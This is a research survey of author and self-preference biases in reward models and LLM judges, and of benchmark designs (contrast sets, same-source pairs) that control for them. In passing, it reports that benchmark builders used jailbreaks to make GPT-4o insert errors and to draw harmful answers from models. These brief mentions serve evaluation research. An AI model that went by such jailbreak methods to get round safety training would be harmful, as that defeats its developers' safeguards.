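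Familiarity with a text could also help a model identify its source. Huang and colleagues warn that a detector may rely partly on whether its underlying language model saw a human text during its original training. The same could be true of a reward model, since the human solutions to the MATH500 problems are public.

Detectors also have trouble with new models. At a stricter threshold, the LaTeX detector caught only 39.5% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs and 42.9% of Claude Opus 5.5's, compared with an average of 82.4% for the models in its training data. Adding examples amounting to about 1.5% of the training set raised these figures to 78.9% and 68.4%. A reward model's preference for one model's style may likewise not extend to the next generation of models.

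On these pairs, a source classifier would be the same as the answer-only baseline, which no one seems to have published. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) announces the closest project, a shared task in which participants decide whether a person or an AI system wrote the reasoning and final answer to a question, mainly in mathematics, coding and finance.

### Programs

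Bisztray and colleagues had eight language models write 32,000 programs in C. A fine-tuned classifier was 97.6% accurate at distinguishing GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's, and 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five models wrote a program. For JavaScript, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.8% accuracy with five models and 88.5% with twenty.

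Much of this signal remains when surface features are removed. Accuracy was still 91% after the researchers removed comments and spacing, and 93% after they shortened the names of variables and functions. Programs by the same model were also more alike in how data moves between variables, with a median similarity of about 0.40, compared with 0.19 for programs by different models.

These scores may be slightly too high. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 250 tasks. If programs for the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, the classifier could have learned how a model usually solves that task instead of the model's general style.

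The results matter for benchmarks that compare whole programs by different models, but matter little for RewardBench's code pairs, where the two programs are often nearly identical.

### A detector used as a judge

The most direct test of how well a judge can score on a preference benchmark from authorship alone comes from creative writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts. Experts judged which text was better written in four of the datasets, and website users did so in the fifth, LM Arena. The judges tested on the benchmark included an earlier version of Pangram, which simply preferred whichever text looked less machine-written, and Skywork-8B, a reward model that scores 93% on RewardBench.

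| Dataset | Texts compared | Pairs | Pangram | Skywork-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human against machine | 1,120 | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Art or Artifice | Human against machine, or two by machines | 144 | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| LAMP | Machine drafts and versions edited by experts | 1,206 | 56.5% | 54.2% |
| LM Arena | Two by machines | 1,959 | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Style Mimic | Two by humans | 300 | 47.3% | 34.0% |
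| Average of the five | | | 65.0% | 60.5% |

Pangram scored higher overall than Skywork-8B and every general-purpose language model in the comparison, including OpenAI's o3 at 64.3%, although it isn't designed to measure quality. Nearly all of its advantage came from pairs with one human and one machine text. It was close to chance when both texts had the same kind of author. Without Synthetic Mirror, its average would be 56.2%.

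A perfect score on Synthetic Mirror also means that the human text was the better one in every pair, so a judge can get every pair right just by favouring human writing. A judge that favours machine writing would fail. GPT-4o came close to failing completely, scoring 7.5% because it chose the machine's text in more than nine out of ten pairs.

Skywork-8B's score could have fallen from 93% to 60.5% without source detection, because literary quality differs from most of what RewardBench tests and LM Arena's votes are so noisy that no judge scored above 60% there. Its results on the separate datasets are more informative. It did best on Synthetic Mirror, where source and quality coincide, and much worse than guessing on Style Mimic, which pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by creative-writing students. A good general sense of literary quality would be unlikely to produce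 both results.

Even so, these scores don't establish that Skywork-8B ranked the texts by source. Machine-written fiction tends to be full of clichés, so a judge that penalized clichés would do well on Synthetic Mirror for a legitimate reason, though it might not help in choosing between two accomplished human writers. Pangram's 100% shows that the source can be detected from the text and that detecting it would be enough to win every pair. But Synthetic Mirror has no opposed pairs, so it can't show whether a reward model relies on the source.

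## Whether reward models favour particular authors

Even if a text contains clues to its author, they may not affect a reward model's score. High scores for one language model's answers don't prove that the reward model favours that language model, because the answers may be good. Researchers therefore need another standard for how well an author's answers should score. Some have used human votes, and others the scores that different reward models or judges gave the same answers.

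### Scores compared with human votes

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, took their standard from Chatbot Arena, which turns its users' votes into an Elo rating for each language model, as chess federations do for players. The gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that model O should win against a reference model R:

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

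Five reward models scored the answers of 24 language models to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. Language models with higher ratings generally got higher scores, as they should if reward models predict what people like. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model with a rating of 1216, which often scored higher than much stronger models. AlpacaEval's own language-model judge also overrated it, giving it a win rate of 72.4%, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o-mini, which has a rating of 1272.

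To measure such errors, Zhu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each gap between the two models' scores into a probability. The average over all prompts is W, the win rate that the reward model implies for model O. The Mismatch Degree (MD) compares it with P(O), the win rate that the human votes imply:

$$\text{MD} = \frac{|W - P(O)|}{\max(P(O),\, 1 - P(O))}$$

Mismatch Degree divides the error in a reward model's implied win rate by the largest error possible, so it lies between 0 and 1. By the Elo formula, the Gemma model should win about 42% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, so the largest possible error is about 58 points. Skywork's reward model had a Mismatch Degree of 0.639 on this pair, which means an error of about 37 points and an implied win rate of about 79%.

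The other four reward models had Mismatch Degrees from 0.162 to 0.554, but these are hard to compare because the measure depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose two reward models rank every pair the same way and prefer the Gemma model's answer in 80% of them. If one always separates the answers by 5 points and the other by 0.5, their Mismatch Degrees would be about 0.65 and 0.26.

The overrated language models had all gone through preference optimization, which trains a model directly on chosen and rejected answers. Zhu and colleagues then scored all 228 language models with answers in AlpacaEval, and small models trained this way again did surprisingly well. The reward models seem to favour language models with this training. It may teach habits that reward models score highly, whether or not people like them.

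### Correcting the preference

Zhu and colleagues then tried to remove the preference. They had the Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 prompts, and found the constant they had to add to the Gemma model's scores to make its implied win rate match the human votes. This constant was negative for Skywork's reward model, so GPT-4o-mini now won some pairs that the Gemma model had won before. They trained the reward model further on these corrected labels. As a control, they also trained a copy on its own uncorrected labels, and another on about 55,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows each version's accuracy on RM-Bench.

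| Version of Skywork's reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 95.9% |
| Trained on its own labels | 68.9% | 61.9% | 53.1% | 95.9% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 73.9% | 62.4% | 53.9% | 95.8% |
| Trained on Arena votes | 56.9% | 61.4% | 51.4% | 71.7% |

The corrected labels raised accuracy on chat by 5.2 points but made little difference in mathematics and code. They also cut the Mismatch Degree from 0.639 to 0.03, whereas the Arena votes only cut it to 0.459. The other four reward models gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on chat, and the one with the lowest Mismatch Degree gained the least.

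A weaker preference for the Gemma model's formatting is a more likely explanation for the improvement than a new preference for GPT-like text, since GPT-4o wrote both answers in most RM-Bench pairs. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the winning answers as in the losing ones. Afterwards the ratio was 0.61. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87, so the new labels penalize both emojis and bold text. The ratio for length hardly changed.

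Formatting matters less when the task is to find a mistake in a calculation, which may be why mathematics scores barely changed. The original mismatch was also smallest on mathematics and reasoning prompts, at 0.322, compared with 0.894 on factual questions.

### A lean towards the base model

A reward model may also favour the writing of its base model, the language model developers built it from. Malik and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their benchmark paper, using 977 prompts that eight language models had answered. Because reward models use different scales, the team converted the scores for each prompt into ranks, then averaged the reciprocals of these ranks, as in RewardMATH's partial-credit score.

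Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) ranked answers from their own model family higher than reward models built on the other two did. Malik and colleagues describe this preference as slight but statistically significant.

The eight language models didn't write equally good answers, but this doesn't undermine the comparison. If Tulu's answers were excellent, every reward model should have ranked them highly. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, set out the reasoning formally for language-model judges. They write the average support that judge j gives to author c as a sum:

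$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's generosity, b_c is the author's strength, and γ_jc is any extra support that this judge gives to this author. The difference between one judge's support for two authors includes the authors' strengths, but comparing two judges' support for the same author cancels out that author's strength. Generosity also cancels out, because every judge distributes the same total support. The same is true of ranks, since each reward model assigns each rank once.

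Awuni and colleagues applied this to 9,312 judgements by models from four open families. Each judge assessed answers from another model in its family, never its own. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a win as half when swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The last two columns compare the two ways of measuring the preference, in percentage points.

| Family | Support from own family's judge | Support from the other judges | Same judge, own family minus others | Same author, own judge minus others |
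|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

With the author held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias, and the average bias across all four families is 6.7 points. The first measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look impartial because Qwen wrote the best answers in the experiment and Yi wrote the worst.

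Part of this bias comes from familiarity. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. Reward models may inherit some of this familiarity from their base models, but Malik and colleagues didn't test for it.

The team tested whether the lean came from the preference data instead. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's data did, as expected, since Tulu had generated some of the answers in its own data. The lean towards the base model remained when the team compared only reward models trained on the same data. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 with different later training, so the difference between Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models can't come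 only from the text that the original Llama was trained on.

### Self-preference in current judges

Recent judges can show a much larger effect when their own answers are among the candidates. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The group included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The measure of self-preference compares the rank r that a model gives its own answer with the average rank that the other J − 1 judges give it:

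$$D = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

If the other seven judges place an answer 4.5th on average and its author places it third, D is 1.5. D averaged 1.22 places across the experiment, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this average by only 0.09 places. In a second test, on simulated consultations with patients, D averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

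This is close to the design that Malik and colleagues used, since many evaluators rank the same answers, but the result could also reflect agreement about content. A model that recommends a certain drug as the best first treatment will also rate other answers higher if they recommend it. It would then rank its own answer highly even if someone had reworded it beyond recognition. A reward model could likewise favour the same factual claims as its base model. Neither experiment separates agreement about content from a preference for a style of writing.

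Self-preference is also less uniform in other experiments. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed almost no bias. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced judges' wrong answers with other models' wrong answers, 44% of their experiments showed no self-preference or the reverse. For instance, GPT-4 supported its own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries, though these figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries.

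Training a judge to reason at length does not reliably solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues had judges choose between answers by the overrated Gemma model and by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. The Arena ratings imply that the Gemma model should win about 29% of the time. A judge fine-tuned on preference data chose it 66% of the time, while the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 chose it 23% and 21% of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 comes from the same company as DeepSeek-V3. *Beyond the Surface* found that two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B still overrated their own answers, sometimes by at least as much as the ordinary chat version did.

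### Author identity as a memorized shortcut

A reward model can also learn to favour an author from its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how this happens by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They define memorization as the difference that seeing a pair makes to the probability of ranking it correctly:

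$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training data}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

If reward models give the chosen answer an average probability of 90% after training on a pair and 60% without training on it, the pair's memorization is 0.3. A high value usually means that the pair breaks a rule the models learn from the rest of the data.

The researchers used two datasets: PRISM, which has 57,900 pairs with answers by 21 language models, and Community Alignment, which has 137,000 pairs with answers by only one, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers described each pair by features such as length, politeness and the strength of the user's preference. For PRISM, they could also use the names of the two models that wrote the answers. They trained a small neural network to predict memorization from these features and calculated how much each group of features changed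 its predictions. The next table shows the average effects of three groups for PRISM, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Group of features | Average effect on ranking held-out pairs | Average effect on memorization | Variation in memorization explained by this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2% |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.11 | 0.25 | 21% |
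| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1% |

Author identity had the largest average effect on both outcomes, but on its own it explains very little of the variation in memorization (last column). Its importance seems to depend on how it combines with other features, and the strength of the user's preference would rank first under a different measure of importance.

The reward models strongly favoured some of the 21 authors over others. On held-out pairs, they did much worse when the user had chosen the answer by the less favoured author. Much of this difference disappeared on pairs they had been trained on. In the terms of the crossed design, the reward models had learned a rule that worked on aligned pairs and had to memorize opposed pairs individually.

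The reward models also did worse when the same language model had written both answers. They may have been relying on who wrote each answer, but these pairs may also be harder. Many come from later turns of a conversation, where PRISM took both answers from the model that had won the first turn.

Other shortcuts are possible even with a single author. In Community Alignment, users with less formal education stood out, apparently because nearly all of them joined in a separate recruitment wave.

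The reward models in these experiments were small, with 1 billion parameters, and the researchers updated only about 2% as many during training. A model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. Training ran for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one, so the experiment probably shows more memorization than ordinary training would. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal estimates. A preference learned from PRISM's 21 authors would affect a benchmark only if the benchmark contained text by those authors or others who write like them.

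### Human writing and chatbot writing

Research on detecting machine-written text provided an early sign that reward models respond to authorship. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) reported that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored chatbots' writing higher than human writing. A randomly chosen GPT-4 story outscored a randomly chosen human story 92.8% of the time, even though the model had not been trained as a detector. After the researchers trained it to score machine text even higher, the figure rose to 98.8%.

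They attribute the original preference to how developers train chatbots. A chatbot that has learned to produce highly rated text may eventually outscore the people whose preferences the reward model was supposed to learn. This explanation resembles the one for the overrated Gemma model.

But not all reward models share this preference. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tested the same OpenAssistant model on text by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Machine text had a 70% to 73% chance of scoring higher than human text on the three main tasks. For two newer reward models from the GRM series, the chance was 45% to 51%, about what random scores would give. An average near 50% could still result from opposite preferences, for example if a reward model favoured one chatbot's text over human text but human text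 over another chatbot's.

The same paper describes a kind of reward model that separates people from chatbots far better. The theory behind direct preference optimization shows that a chatbot and the base model it came from together define an implicit reward for any text y:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

An implicit reward model compares the probabilities that the chat version and the base version of a language model give to a text, and the reward is high if chat training made the text more likely. With a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models, machine text had a higher reward than human text about 97% of the time on the main tasks, and over 99% of the time when a larger Llama model had written the machine text. An implicit reward model may therefore favour text from its own family, much as the ordinary reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment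 did.

These results don't predict that reward models will fail on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The incorrect solutions there come from base GPT-4, not a chatbot, so Lee and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to them.

### Sensitivity to particular styles

*One Bias After Another* reports a more direct measurement of how reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. The researchers took 2,400 pairs of answers by 24 language models and calculated how predictable each answer was to ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some answers are easy for every model to predict, so the team subtracted the median result for the other nine models:

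$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y \mid x)$$

Here s_m is the average log-probability per byte that model m gives to answer y after prompt x. If an answer gets −0.50 from a Llama model and a median of −0.60 from the other models, the difference is 0.10, so the answer is unusually typical of that Llama model. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between these differences and the scores from each of five reward models.

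The correlations for each reward model had an average absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12. With 4,800 answers, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.01. For some language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squaring these values suggests that similarity to a particular model's style accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases. The best recent reward models were about as sensitive to these similarities as an older one from OpenAssistant.

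The paper classes this sensitivity to style as difficult to remove. For simpler biases, the researchers looked for a direction in the reward model's internal activations. For length, they subtracted the average activation for concise answers from the average for verbose ones, and removed the resulting direction from every new activation. This reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy. They expect style sensitivity to be harder to correct this way because style is mixed up with signs of quality.

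It's hard to say how much of the sensitivity is a fault, because the experiment doesn't hold the quality of the answers fixed. If answers that resemble a strong model's writing also tend to be better, a perfect reward model's scores would correlate with that resemblance too.

### Whether the preferences are deserved

Good evidence suggests that reward models mostly prefer the same authors that people do. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, average scores generally rose with the ratings based on human votes. On PRISM, the reward models and the users agreed on how to order just over 90% of pairs among the 21 authors. Chen and colleagues found that strong models used as judges favour their own answers mainly because those answers are more often correct.

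A reward model can rank authors as people do without being able to judge individual answers. A model that learned only how often each author wins, and gave every answer its author's average score, would rank the 21 authors exactly as people do but couldn't tell an author's good answers from the bad ones. Opposed pairs are the useful test of this, and the PRISM reward models did poorly on them.

The studies also differ in how well they separate a preference for an author from a preference for better answers.

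| Study | Type of evaluator | Allowance for quality | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reward models | Human votes on each language model as a whole | Arena users ask different questions |
| Malik and colleagues | Reward models | Same answers ranked by reward models with other base models | Shared beliefs about content |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Reward models | Strength of each user's preference, as a separate feature | Some authors write better answers |
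| Lee and colleagues | Reward model | None | People may also prefer the machine's text |
| *One Bias After Another* | Reward models | None | Some styles accompany better answers |
| Awuni and colleagues | Judges | Same authors assessed by other judges, plus human labels for 248 pairs | Small differences in quality that the labels missed |
| Ansari and colleagues | Judges | Same answers ranked by other judges | Shared medical beliefs |
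| Roytburg and colleagues | Judges | Other models' wrong answers to the same questions | Some wrong answers are worse than others |

The human labels in Awuni and colleagues' experiment are a useful check because they don't depend on any language model. Adding them to the analysis changed the coefficient for the family effect only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. But the check is coarse, because the two people whose labels the team used agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

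Agreement with people's tastes does not justify a reward model's preference for an author when the benchmark measures correctness. Roytburg and colleagues used checkable answers in some of their tests, but only with judges. For reward models, the nearest equivalent is Kim and colleagues' experiment with rewritten mathematics solutions. The change of author hardly affected some reward models and strongly affected others, in both directions.

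## Contrast sets and pairs written by the same source

A reward model's preference for one source can affect its accuracy only when the two answers in a pair come from different sources. Benchmark builders can prevent this by taking both answers from the same source or by editing a correct answer to make it wrong.

### Small edits that change the right label

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the people who build a test set also make small edits by hand to some of its items, usually changing the correct label. One of their items pairs a photograph of two chow dogs with an accurate sentence about it. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false but leaves nearly every other word in place.

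A contrast set is a sample of such items, all close to an original item x:

$$C(x) \subset \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

Here y′ is the right label for the edited item x′, d measures how much two items differ, and ε is a small limit on that difference. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for d and rely on experts to judge which edits are small. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every item correctly.

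The edits leave any misleading cue in place, as Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises do, so a model that relies on the cue will now be wrong. Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and leading models' scores fell by up to 25%. One person produced roughly 1,000 items in about a week.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" advises against consulting a model while editing test items, because the items would then reflect that model's particular weaknesses. It also expresses doubt that software can write good edits, since the software would usually have to be able to do the task already. Most reward model benchmarks depart from this advice and have language models write the wrong answers. A contrast set can't prove that a model has the intended ability, because nobody can write every possible edit.

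### A contrast set for one mathematics answer

Suppose a question reads, "A shop cuts the price of a £50 coat by 20%, then raises the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now?" The same person writes every solution. The correct one reads, "The cut takes off 20% of £50, which is £10, so the price falls to £40. The rise adds 20% of £40, which is £8. The coat now costs £48."

The author then alters one inference by taking the percentage of the wrong price. The second sentence becomes "The rise adds 20% of £50, which is £10", and the last becomes "The coat now costs £50". The last sentence has to change too because otherwise the solution would contradict itself, and a reward model could detect that without understanding percentages.

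Next, someone checks that £48 is right, that £50 is wrong, and that the edited solution contains no other mistake. The words "the new price" rule out a reading under which £50 would be correct.

That other reading also suggests a useful edit to the question. If the shop instead raises the price "by 20% of the original £50", the solution ending in £50 becomes correct and the one ending in £48 becomes wrong. The wording of both solutions stays the same, so a solution's author, length or smoothness can't reveal whether it is correct.

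Finally, the author makes a more elaborate version of each solution by adding the same heading and the same closing remark about percentages. Each question now has two correct and two incorrect solutions, and pairing each correct solution with each incorrect one gives four pairs. The styles match in two of them. The correct solution is more elaborate in the third pair, and the incorrect one is in the fourth. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

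| Imaginary reward model | Original question | Edited question | All pairs | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| Always favours the elaborate style | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 | No |
| Always favours the solutions ending in £48 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 | No |

A reward model that scores at random would also win half the pairs on average. For each question, it would have a one in six chance of scoring both correct solutions above both incorrect ones, so it would be consistent on the whole set about 3% of the time.

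This design prevents a preference for a source from affecting the result. To measure that preference, researchers would add a second author's solutions and use the crossed design.

### Pairs from a single language model

RM-Bench applies much of this design on a larger scale. GPT-4o wrote both answers in the benchmark's mathematics, code and chat pairs. For the 529 mathematics pairs and 228 code pairs, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and used known solutions and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. For chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. People then checked both versions. In part of the Safety section, however, an uncensored version of Llama wrote the rejected answers to 284 dangerous prompts, so source and label are still correlated there.

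The table shows accuracy by style. The correct answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs. The last two rows come from *Patterning in Practice*.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
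| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

These averages give the four subject areas equal weight, which hides large differences between them. The first Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety but 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. On the hard pairs, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it usually preferred the wrong answer when that answer had more detail or formatting.

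The same model had scored 97.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. InternLM2-7B fell from 94.9% on RewardBench's pairs to 71.4% on this benchmark. Both benchmarks take their problems from MATH, but the drop doesn't measure the effect of authorship alone, because GPT-4o's mistakes may be harder to find than base GPT-4's.

The newer Skywork models do far better. In most normal pairs, the two answers have the same author and style, so a score of 95% is good evidence that the reward model can detect errors. Even a perfect checker would be marked wrong on mislabelled pairs, so a score of 96.9% also suggests that no more than about 3% of the labels are wrong.

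Hard accuracy on its own can be misleading. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted the training pairs to make a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B better at hard pairs and worse at easy ones. Hard accuracy rose 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell 14.0 points and normal accuracy fell 1.5. The model lost much of its preference for elaborate answers without getting better at finding mistakes.

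Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench predicts how language models perform after training with a reward model. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The test covered only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

*JudgeBench* (2024) also pairs a right answer with a wrong one by the same strong model, but doesn't rewrite them in different styles. Its questions come from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. According to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), GPT-4-class models wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude-3-class models wrote the other 270. Researchers can therefore check whether a result depends on one model family's writing. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models scored between 59%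 and 64% on the GPT-4-class pairs.

Low scores on JudgeBench don't prove that reward models normally depend on source cues. If a strong model gives both right and wrong answers to a question, the question is probably near the limit of its ability, and it may be just as hard for a reward model. The labels are also imperfect because some of the questions are multiple choice, so an answer can reach the right letter by faulty reasoning and still count as correct.

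### Answers from a pool of models

Using a single model removes differences between authors, but the results may apply only to that model's writing and mistakes. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues instead collected answers from 20 language models for 1,865 prompts, along with some human-written answers.

For mathematics, eight models each answered every question five times, and the most common answer became the reference. A smaller language model then marked each solution against that reference. The team found these marks unreliable, partly because of differences in rounding and units, and checked every item by hand.

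Using a pool of models prevents any one of them from always supplying the correct answer, but stronger models will still supply correct answers more often. In the Safety subset, most recent models correctly declined harmful requests, so the team had to add models with weak safeguards and use jailbreaks to get enough bad answers. A reward model could therefore still score somewhat higher by recognising which model wrote an answer.

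The subset on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", differs in that all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether a poor answer that obeys the instruction should beat a good one that doesn't. The top reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3% on this subset and 77.6% on mathematics. The gap may have nothing to do with authorship, since checking for a missing letter is probably hard for many reward models.

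Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison with the Factuality subset. They built some versions in which one model wrote all four answers to a prompt, and others that mixed answers from nine models at random. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85.

If reward models strongly favoured some chatbots, the mixed versions should have been harder, unless those chatbots were also right more often. The result suggests that source had little effect among these nine chatbots. It is much weaker evidence about pairs like those in RewardBench's mathematics subset, where the correct answer always comes from a person and the wrong one from a base model.

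### Traces of a deliberate mistake

Asking a model for a wrong answer can change how it writes, as the story-completion test showed. Some of the incorrect answers in the Factuality subset came from models told to make subtle errors, while others were ordinary mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had the most trouble when all the incorrect answers were ordinary mistakes. This may be because deliberate errors are more obvious, or because the instruction changes the writing in other ways.

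In RM-Bench's chat pairs, the corrupted answers are longer than the correct ones. In the detailed plain-text versions, they average 406 tokens, compared with 351 for the correct answers, and the formatted versions differ by a similar proportion. In mathematics, where GPT-4o made its mistakes unprompted, correct answers average 500 tokens and incorrect ones 504. A preference for shorter answers would therefore help in chat even when the two answers are supposed to match in style. This may partly explain why SOLAR, which did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, had the highest chat score among the top 20 reward models (78.6%) but was close to guessing on mathematics and code.

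GPT-4o made the short versions by summarizing the detailed answers, and in chat they average only 40 tokens. A summary that short could leave out the false fact that was supposed to make the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues describe checking the answers before GPT-4o summarized them.

Personalized RewardBench also has one model write both answers. Gemini 3 Flash received a list of what a particular user wanted, then wrote a chosen answer that followed the list and a rejected answer that avoided it. *Personalized RewardBench* tested whether simple classifiers could identify the chosen answer from style. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, and another used five measurements, including sentence length and punctuation. They picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time.

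The paper treats these scores as evidence that style can't reliably separate the answers. But six reward models scored only 60% to 68% on the same benchmark, so the style classifiers did nearly as well as some of them, though they may have used different cues.

The paper's paraphrase test is more direct. Another language model paraphrased every answer, which reduced the word overlap within pairs from 0.40 to 0.34. The six reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, so they probably didn't rely much on exact wording. The size of this change is uncertain, though, because three models' original scores differ by 5 to 7 points from their averages in the paper's main results.

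Asking for an answer that avoids what the user wants may also make the answer worse in general. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 5.0 out of 5 for relevance and the rejected ones between 4.5 and 4.6. A reward model could use this difference to pick the chosen answer without any information about the user.

### Answers to a different question

The edited question about the coat avoids these problems because it changes which answer is right while leaving both answers the same. LLMBar's adversarial pairs work similarly, since many of the wrong answers respond to a closely related instruction.

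In LLMBar's Neighbor subset, weaker models wrote the correct answers and stronger models wrote the incorrect ones, which made the incorrect answers more appealing on the surface. These are opposed pairs for any reward model that favours the writing of stronger models. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced LLMBar, found that judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs as a whole, and that even the best GPT-4 judges did clearly worse than human experts.

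The table shows results from *RewardBench* (2024), which includes LLMBar's pairs. In the Natural subset, nobody designed the wrong answer to mislead. In GPTInst, a language model wrote the related instruction.

| Reward model | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.0% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
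| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 75.0% | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 70.0% | 73.1% | 18.5% |

A reward model that checked whether each answer followed its instruction should do well on both adversarial subsets. The last two models scored above 70% on Neighbor and no more than 25% on GPTInst, so they were probably responding to some other feature that helped in one subset and hurt in the other. That feature could be a trace of the author, but these scores aren't enough to identify it. The Natural pairs use different instructions from the Neighbor pairs, so the drop from Natural to Neighbor doesn't measure source preference.

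*RMGAP* comes closer to the coat example. Each item has four prompts and four answers, written in different styles by models from a pool of seven. Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would win exactly half the pairs, whichever source models or styles it favoured. The best of the 24 reward models and judges that *RMGAP* tested won 70.0% of pairs. The highest accuracy at choosing the right answer from all four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

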